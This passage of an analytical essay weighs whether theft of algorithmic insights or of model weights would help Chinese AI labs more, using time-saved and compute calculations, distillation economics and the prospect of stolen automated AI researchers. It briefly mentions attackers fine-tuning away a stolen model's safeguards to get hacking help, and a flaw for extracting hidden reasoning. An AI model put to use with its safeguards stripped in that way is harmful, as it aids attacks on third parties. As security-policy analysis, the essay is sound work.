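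In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, covering 356 authors and seven papers, including the V4 paper. The share with purely Chinese careers had barely changed, at 145 of 271. Of the 31 people who appeared on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers, so foreign experience seems more common in the core team than among the rest. The 80 authors with American experience were the most cited, and most of them now work in China.

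So DeepSeek has a stable team that learned its trade mostly in China, with help from people who had studied or worked abroad. Matt White, a senior figure at the foundation that oversees PyTorch, found a similar mix at other labs in April 2026. White reports in *Eight Days in China* that most Chinese AI engineers learned to build reinforcement-learning systems and low-level chip software on the job, not at university. White is friendly with many of the labs, but their published work supports this part of the account. These labs already have this practical skill, which a stolen document wouldn't supply. They would still lack knowledge specific to the victim, such as why its engineers chose one setting over another.

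### What the labs learn from each other

The Chinese labs also learn from one another. All the labs White visited praised DeepSeek's methods, especially GRPO, and many had adopted them. Alibaba's Qwen team trains its models with VERL, reinforcement-learning software that ByteDance wrote and maintains. Researchers from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other companies had dinner together during White's visit, and at such dinners they can share details that papers omit.

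AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* makes a stronger claim, based on off-the-record conversations in early 2026. People in the industry said that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 were built on DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2. One said there was a view at their company that months of experiments could achieve less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. AI Proem did not verify these accounts and warns that they understate the other labs' engineering. "Built on" probably refers to DeepSeek's design, since Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 itself and then trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens.

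The same people described a market in second-hand training data. In their example, an American developer pays about $10 million for expert-written examples and gets one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese labs then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. If this happens often, Chinese labs can legally learn within months what kinds of data a leading American lab considers worth buying.

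This exchange makes theft more valuable in one way, because a lab that got a stolen method working could pass it to the others in an ordinary paper. It also makes theft less valuable, because it helps each lab find the method without stealing it. But White found that the labs often keep new features in private versions of shared software and regard their reinforcement-learning systems as a competitive advantage. At one company, two teams working on the same problem wouldn't show each other their intermediate results.

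### Getting the material to the right engineers

Lindsay expected stolen information to get lost in large volumes of data or stuck between institutions. Volume is less of a problem with algorithmic insights, because many are short. White puts DeepSeek's staff at about 300 and describes Liang Wenfeng as the final decision-maker, so a good idea there wouldn't have to pass through many departments. Moonshot's work on Muon and Alibaba's on GRPO show that both companies can take an outside method, find and fix its faults, and use the result in a major model.

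The labs chose those methods themselves and could discuss them freely. If an intelligence service stole a method, its officers would first have to recognise its importance and then choose a company to receive it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies that produce competitive models. With so many companies, it is more likely that one could use the method, but harder for an official to know which. The chosen company might tell only a few employees, to keep the theft secret. Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts that this would slow absorption, because colleagues need overlapping knowledge to develop an idea. A company that recruited its own spy would get the method directly but would still have to limit who knew about it.

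Even experts find it hard to recognise a valuable method. DeepSeek published GRPO well before o1-preview, but neither DeepSeek nor its readers used it to build a reasoning model until OpenAI showed that one was possible. A stolen description of OpenAI's early work might have looked like one promising project among many.

### Chips and the cost of testing

DeepSeek's reported failure to train on Huawei's chips in 2025 suggests that skill can't always make up for poor equipment. Conditions may have improved since then. White writes that Z.ai trained GLM-5, with 744 billion weights, entirely on Huawei chips, and Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any NVIDIA hardware. However, White writes that about 80 percent of Z.ai's chips come from NVIDIA and that it uses Huawei's mainly for inference. Neither White nor Gul says how much longer training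 took on Chinese chips.

Some insights depend on hardware more than others. A method for dividing work among thousands of fast, well-connected American chips could be useless on a weaker cluster, while a rule for filtering data or rewarding answers would work on almost any hardware.

Every stolen method would still need testing. DeepSeek trained a large model twice to check its eight-bit arithmetic, although NVIDIA's software already supported the format. A stolen record of the victim's own tests could replace only some of this work, because the recipient's model, data and chips would be different. Missing details can also hurt results. The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers had DeepSeek's full paper on R1, but their initial results were still well below DeepSeek's.

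Training also takes time, however good the instructions are. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run could plausibly take three months, during which the leader continues to improve. A reinforcement-learning method can be quicker to use, because a lab can apply it to a model it has already pretrained, as DeepSeek did for R1.

A lack of skilled staff is no longer much of an obstacle for the best Chinese labs. They would still need time to recognise the right material, fill in what is missing, and find enough compute to test it.

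### How much time a theft would save

A simple calculation shows why skill can make a stolen method either more or less valuable. It is an illustration based on assumed numbers, not a published estimate. Let $T_r$ be the time a lab needs to get a method working without theft, counted from the launch of the product that reveals the method. Let $T_i$ be the time it needs to make a stolen version work. A theft on launch day saves

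$$T_r - T_i$$

Greater absorptive capacity shortens both the time a lab needs to reproduce a technique without theft and the time it needs to put stolen instructions into practice. The first two labs in this table are invented. The third is DeepSeek, for which the first time is the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1, and the second is an assumed 60 days.

| Lab | $T_r$ (days) | $T_i$ (days) | Days saved |
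|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Middling | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Very able | 130 | 60 | 70 |

A middling lab gains the most from a stolen insight, because a weak lab can hardly use the method, as the friction argument predicts, and a very able lab would soon have had it anyway. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, stealing the method on launch day could have saved Anthropic about two weeks at most.

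An earlier theft changes this. If it happens $h$ days before launch, the saving is

$$h + T_r - T_i$$

With the very able lab's numbers, a theft 300 days before launch saves 370 days. Most of that saving comes from the victim's head start, which even a highly skilled lab can't overcome if it doesn't know there is anything to look for. A good lab therefore gains most from stealing methods that the victim has long used in secret, especially those that leave no trace in a product.

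The 300 days are an assumption. For comparison, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview 105 days before a public model of about the same ability came out. With a head start that long, the saving would be 175 days.

The assumption of 60 days also becomes less plausible the earlier the theft. Three hundred days before o1-preview was November 2023, when DeepSeek had only just released its first general model. It later found that reinforcement learning on its smaller general models led nowhere. If it had needed 360 days to build a strong enough model and get the method working, the early theft would have saved

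$$300 + 130 - 360 = 70 \text{ days}$$

which is no more than a theft on launch day.

### Converting days into compute

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the estimate that better methods triple effective compute each year. At that rate, the savings of 70 and 370 days are worth

$$3^{70/365} \approx 1.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3^{370/365} \approx 3.0$$

times as much effective compute. A tenfold gap equals

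$$12 \times \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 25 \text{ months}$$

of such progress. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips and otherwise equal methods would therefore still have less than a third of its rival's effective compute after the early theft. The theft at launch would make little difference.

These results depend heavily on the rate of progress, and researchers disagree about it:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.
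- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about threefold from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It includes better data and later training.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute concerned with AI risk, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls.

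| Rate per year | 70 days saved | 370 days saved | Months of progress in a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 1.1× | 1.6× | 59 |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.2× | 3.0× | 25 |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 1.6× | 10× | 12 |
| 60× (MIRI) | 2.2× | 63× | 7 |

MIRI's question is closest to a follower's situation, but its method is fragile. Epoch AI warns that such estimates rest on a handful of models at each level of ability and have sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The higher rates also include gains that a thief of methods would not get. Epoch AI thinks most of the progress may come from better training data, and a thief could steal a technique for preparing data and still have to produce the data.

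The conversion also assumes that the theft moved all of a lab's methods forward by 370 days, which would be reasonable only if the thief had lasting access to everything the victim was developing. The gain from a single method depends on how good the method is. Muon roughly halves the compute needed for pretraining, so a lab that stole it a year early would have had about twice the effective compute for a year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the step from ordinary models to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. A lab that stole that method early, and could use it, would have gained much more than threefold in effective compute until the others caught up.

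### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that works well for OpenAI may do less for a lab with fewer chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small language models trained with and without well-known recent improvements. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and their benefit didn't grow with the size of the training run.

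The big exception was the transformer, which the team compared with the LSTM, an earlier design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, the team estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold.

Epoch AI gives figures from the experiments that show how fast the advantage grew, from 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ operations to 26-fold at $3\times10^{16}$. If it kept growing at that pace, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would get an advantage smaller by a factor of

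$$10^{\log(26/6.3)/\log 30} \approx 2.6$$

This is an extreme case, because few methods matter as much as the transformer. Epoch AI also points out that the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the researchers extrapolated their results.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with more compute gain more from new algorithms. Some stolen methods are therefore less valuable to a thief with few chips. Knowing which methods to try becomes more valuable, because an excellent method can look mediocre or even harmful in small experiments. A smaller lab could easily test such a method and reject it, whereas a stolen graph of the victim's large runs would show that it was worth pursuing.

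Stolen methods also overlap with the methods a lab already uses. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. A lab that already uses Muon, a mixture of experts and efficient attention should expect a smaller gain from a new method than its inventors measured against an older design.

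### Records of failed experiments

Companies seldom publish what didn't work, and this may be among the most useful information a thief could take. The recipient can use it without any engineering work, and saves compute by not repeating the failed experiments.

The possible savings are large because AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this split from company disclosures and the size of published models.

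| Company | Research compute over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Suppose Z.ai used stolen records to avoid a quarter of its other research spending and put the money into final runs. The share spent on final runs would rise 2.8-fold, from 12.3 to about 34 percent. MiniMax's share would rise about 1.9-fold. These gains are similar in size to the threefold gain from stealing methods 300 days early. The assumed quarter may be too high, because the other spending also pays for generating training data and for models the companies never release.

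Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers already save this way by learning from the leaders. A company that copies successfully should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

Records of failure can also mislead. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning failed on its smaller models but worked on large ones, so a rival who had stolen only the early results might have given up on the method. Sometimes a method fails because researchers haven't found the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues cite SGD, a simple optimizer long considered unsuitable for transformers until later work found that careful tuning removed nearly all of its disadvantage. The recipient would need to know how large each failed experiment was and how hard the team had tried to make it work.

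### When companies publish less

The labs absorbed most of their outside techniques from published work. As less work is published, $T_r$ gets longer and theft becomes more attractive. A company that improved its training without saying how, and sold the result as just another model, would reveal much less than OpenAI did when it launched o1.

Chinese companies are also becoming more selective about what they release. White found that nearly every lab releases strong models with open weights but offers its most capable systems only as a paid service. An engineer at Z.ai said the company's commercial staff wanted to publish less of the engineers' work. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. If this continues, each Chinese lab will have to discover more for itself, including methods that another Chinese lab already has.

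Secrecy also lengthens $T_i$. Moonshot was able to fix Muon quickly partly because other researchers were discussing its faults. A lab that received a stolen method from an unpublished line of research would have no related papers to consult and no outside results to compare with its own. For a very able lab, secrecy probably lengthens $T_r$ more than $T_i$, because the lab can run its own tests once it knows what to test. A weaker lab that depends on other people's explanations could find a stolen method harder to use than it would if related research were public.

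### How large the effect could be

The best statistical evidence against a large effect comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared the training compute of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models, and each company's own techniques and data contributed much less. They mattered far more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

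This evidence weakens the argument that theft would help less than it seems to. The compute behind the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, so almost any improvement in method looks small by comparison. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain is 13 percent of a 5,000-fold difference but 48 percent of a tenfold one, which is closer to the compute gap between Chinese and American labs.

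Mertens and colleagues also found that multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. At that rate, a model that answers half the questions correctly would rise to about 52 percent with the theft at launch, about 59 percent with the early theft, and 69 percent with ten times the compute.

Epoch AI supports its doubts about copying with economic research in which a 10 percent rise in other firms' research on similar technology raised a company's market value by only 2 to 3 percent. It also argues that leaders can copy followers, but this applies less to stolen methods than to published ones. The victim of a theft already has the method, so only the thief gains and the gap in methods shrinks.

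Stealing algorithmic insights can at most close the gap in methods between a Chinese lab and its victim. A lab that stole all of the victim's methods would still have fewer chips. The Chinese labs already have good methods of their own, so the gap may be small. If it is, even a complete theft would add little beyond what they would soon work out themselves.

Theft would most plausibly have a large effect if a lab had discovered something as important as reasoning models and kept it secret. It could also plausibly have a large effect if a thief had access for years and got each new method, along with the failed attempts, long before anyone else. The gain would then come mainly from the victim's head start, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have the skill to use much of it. A single insight leaked close to launch would probably save them a couple of months, if they recognised its importance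 and had the compute to test it.

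## Whether stolen weights are less necessary

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stealing a model's weights with stealing an insight. A thief with a frontier model's weights can run it, adapt it and profit from it almost at once, without doing any research. An insight doesn't come with a model to run, but the thief can apply it to several generations of their own models, which the study calls a "generative advantage". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot already build models within months of the frontier, so the ability to build better ones might seem worth more to them than a copy of somebody else's.

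### A file that ages

Suppose that a lab trails the frontier by $L$ months and needs $d$ months to get a stolen model running. If it steals the model on release day, it gets that level of ability earlier than its own work would have provided it by

$$L - d$$

months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when CAISI judged DeepSeek to be about eight months behind. With one month of preparation, a theft that day would have gained DeepSeek seven months. For a lab as close as Moonshot was in October, 64 days behind on Raschka's measure, the gain would have been about one month. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra by early September, so a lab that relied on the stolen GPT-5.5 would have been a generation behind again within five months.

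Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that some governments might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model's weights, but doubts that the weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

*Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to train it would do little for China, whereas American algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. It also predicted that American labs would be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. Chinese labs have stayed within months of them. The essay's argument would imply that leaks are the reason, but published methods, Chinese labs' own research and distillation could explain much of it.

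Insights are also easier to smuggle out than weights because they take up far less data. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, puts a valuable share of a month's new secrets at about one kilobyte and a frontier model at two terabytes. But insights can also go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

### Compute already spent

Chinese labs have plenty of know-how but too few chips, whereas the reasoning so far is based on the assumption that a thief lacks know-how. A lab that steals a method still has to pay for a training run. Stealing the weights saves it the compute for that run, because someone else has already trained the model.

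Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train and OpenAI's o1 about $4\times10^{25}$. It calls the second figure a "speculative guesstimate", which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its GPT-4o model and used relatively little compute for the later training. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips averaged about $8\times10^{17}$ operations per second between them while pretraining V3. At that speed, the two totals would take

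$$\frac{4\times10^{24}}{8\times10^{17}} \approx 58 \text{ days} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4\times10^{25}}{8\times10^{17}} \approx 580 \text{ days}$$

Running a model takes far less. Training needs about $6N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of active weights, but a finished model needs only about $2N$, because it makes predictions without working out how to change its weights. A thief who generated $T$ tokens would spend as much arithmetic as the victim had spent on training only when

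$$2NT = 6ND, \quad\text{or}\quad T = 3D$$

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens of use.

However, a thief saves only what it would have needed to build an equally good model itself, and a skilled lab can often do that with less than the victim used. If Epoch AI's figures are right, DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics with a tenth of the compute, so a stolen o1 would have saved it 58 days of mathematical training rather than 580. But R1 was well behind o1 on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, and larger pretraining runs usually help with that kind of knowledge, so a lab that wanted everything o1 could do would have saved more than 58 days.

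R1 may also have needed little compute partly because DeepSeek benefited from compute used by American labs. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used American models' outputs to train both V3 and R1. DeepSeek has denied using OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1. If the allegation is true, R1 would have required more than $4\times10^{24}$ operations without that help.

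The stored compute also loses value as methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, a model that takes $4\times10^{25}$ operations to train today would take about $1.9\times10^{25}$ in eight months and $4.4\times10^{24}$ in two years. So weights are worth most to a lab short of chips when they are new, come from a very large training run, and cover a wide range of skills.

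### What a skilled lab could do with the files

A skilled lab could do much more with stolen weights than run them. For example, it could train the model further with its own data and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's work on R1 showed that this can take far less compute than pretraining.

The lab could also use the stolen model as a teacher. Unlike a paying customer, someone with the weights can read all the reasoning and record the probability of every possible next token, which makes the original form of distillation possible. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, the lab would have to convert between their vocabularies.

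*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw that let them move hidden reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. A thief with the weights wouldn't need such a flaw to get the reasoning. Banerjee adds that attackers could fine-tune away a model's safeguards. The model would then answer the hacking questions that Anthropic blocks, and Kimi K3 trailed American models badly in hacking.

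Teaching doesn't take many chips. To generate 4 billion tokens, Epoch AI's figure for distilling R1, a teacher with 100 billion active weights would need

$$2\times10^{11}\times 4\times10^{9} = 8\times10^{20}$$

operations, or 0.02 percent of R1's training compute. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, but even a hundredfold penalty would leave the cost at 2 percent. The usual limits of distillation still apply.

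Weights are less useful as a source of methods. They show the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and experts and the form of attention, but Banerjee thinks they reveal little else. An exception would be a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief might get it to repeat their contents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accordingly include limits on training models with secret insights in their second security level.

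### The chips and software to run it

The thief still needs hardware to run the model. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a single copy would fill most of three servers. Any serious lab could get those 24 chips, which would be enough to study the model or slowly collect answers from it, but serving millions of users would take many thousands.

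American export rules have, if anything, made it easier for Chinese labs to run a stolen model than to train their own, because NVIDIA's H20 and Huawei's chips both suit inference better than training. *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, an early 2025 essay, argues that if China steals leading American models, the main remaining difference will be compute. It concludes that export controls would then have to cover chips for running models as well as training them.

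Missing software is a smaller problem for an able lab. A thief might get the weights without the program that runs them, and a design with unfamiliar attention layers would take some work to reconstruct. Engineers who had built Kimi Delta Attention or V4's compressed attention could probably do this, but a small group that had only used other people's software might not.

Selling access to a stolen model would be hard for anyone. Banerjee points out that the thief would have fewer chips and higher costs than the original developer, and that the developer could prove the theft if it had trained the model to react to a secret phrase. DeepSeek and Moonshot usually publish their weights, which would make a copied model even easier to identify. The two labs could use a stolen model internally or train their own models on its answers, but they couldn't sensibly release it.

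### Released and withheld models

A lab can get part of the benefit of stealing a model's weights by paying for access to the model, if it is already on sale. The three American agencies say that distillation on an industrial scale significantly shortens Chinese companies' development times and reduces their costs, but they don't publish a measurement. Outputs are an incomplete substitute for weights, but they are cheap and much easier to get. The investment firm Sequoia says a strong teacher model turns part of an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem, and that is largely true whether the student model's developer owns the teacher or pays for access to it.

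Outsiders can't collect answers from a model that its developer keeps to itself. A thief who took Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic's staff first got it would have gained 105 days on top of the usual lead, because that is how long it took for a comparable model to be released publicly. The advantage would have been even greater in hacking, where the public versions refuse many requests. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it harder for other labs to keep up through distillation.

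The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, argues that unreleased internal models are the ones most worth stealing. It describes a "take and transfer" strategy in which Chinese developers steal one and distil it into smaller models that need fewer chips. DeepSeek had already done the distillation step legally when it trained Qwen models on R1's answers.

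A government may also have few chances to steal weights. Banerjee suggests that the first discovered theft would lead AI companies to tighten their security. In Dean's forecast, China steals an American company's best model in early 2027, and the company then protects its weights better. An intelligence service that expected this response would be foolish to use its best access on a model that anyone could rent a month later. As Chinese labs get better at matching public models, the service has more reason to wait for one that isn't public.

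### A model that can do research

If a stolen model can itself do AI research, the difference between weights, which become obsolete, and insights, which last, matters much less. The thief could use the model to find new methods and keep them after the model was obsolete. *lock down the labs* treats the theft of an automated AI researcher as the worst case, because a country far behind could immediately start automating its own research.

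AI models now do a large part of the research at American labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic used Claude to make these ratings, so they may be too high or too low in ways that are hard to check.

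AI has sped up Anthropic's research less than its staff's estimated output suggests. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, and the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic said its AI research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

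One possible reason is that experiments take time however quickly someone writes the code. Suppose that a model speeds up a share $f$ of a project fourfold, and that the rest is waiting for chips. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/4}$$

The speedup is 1.6 times if half the time is spent waiting, but only 1.2 times if three-quarters is, as might happen at a lab with fewer chips. These shares are assumptions, but they show why the lab that most needs a stolen researcher might gain the least speed from it.

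A model that chooses better experiments could help a lab work around a shortage of chips. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64 percent of the time. This isn't a fair comparison, because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had done badly, but avoiding wrong turns saves compute. Mythos Preview also made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, where a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. That skill would be very valuable to a lab short of chips, though the gains would be smaller in code that its engineers had already optimised.

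The model itself also uses chips. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents worked 3.1 days for every human working day in mid-August. Its median researcher used about $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. At a lab with 300 researchers and 250 working days, the median rate comes to

$$300\times 250\times \$600 = \$45 \text{ million a year}$$

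which is about a fifth of Z.ai's research compute. At $7,000 a day it would be $525 million, more than twice Z.ai's total. A thief would pay only the cost of running the model, without OpenAI's profit, but would have to take the chips from experiments. By November the top researchers' bills had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Udinmwen also reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference. A thief would need inference software to run a stolen model efficiently, and at that failure rate couldn't rely on the model to write it.

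What matters most is how much better the stolen model is than the one the lab already has. If a Chinese lab's own model made its research 1.3 times as fast and a stolen one made it 1.6 times as fast, six months with the stolen model would produce as much progress as

$$6\times\frac{1.6}{1.3}\approx 7.4$$

months with its own. That is a modest prize for a dangerous operation. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes research five times as fast, and with that model the same six months would be worth 23. No company has reported a model with such an effect. A developer that had one would have good reason to keep it in-house, where outsiders couldn't learn from its answers.

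### Who would gain most from what

No one has measured these gains side by side, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Recipient | Weights | Insights | Outputs | Would probably gain most from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able lab short of compute | Save a training run it can't afford and provide an unrestricted teacher | Improve every later model, but need testing on scarce chips | Cheap partial substitute for a released model's weights | Weights, if the model is withheld and well ahead; otherwise long-held secret insights |
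| Able lab with ample compute | Save a few months, unless the model speeds up research | Can test them quickly and use them at full scale | Useful for training data, but it can generate much of its own | Insights |
| Intelligence service or less able group | Provide a working tool without safeguards, if it can find the chips and staff to run it | Little direct use, though it could sell them or pass them on | Available to any customer, but with refusals and account bans | Weights |

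The judgement about the less able group is the most certain, because a method is useless to people who can't train a model. The first row is the least certain. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips could gain more from one excellent secret method than from a model that it would match in four months anyway. DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly fit that row. Alibaba, which has its own data centres, is somewhere between the first and second rows, and any of the three would move towards the second if it could buy or rent enough chips. Chip controls therefore slow these labs down but also make stolen weights more attractive to them.

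Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably taken many of its algorithmic secrets already, and the two are worth more together, since a thief can use the secrets to improve the model. Strict security slows research, so defenders have to choose what to protect most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth of their five security levels and its insights only at the second, because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. That would be sensible against an intelligence service that wants a hacking tool, but the less protected insights would be more useful to a skilled lab with enough chips.
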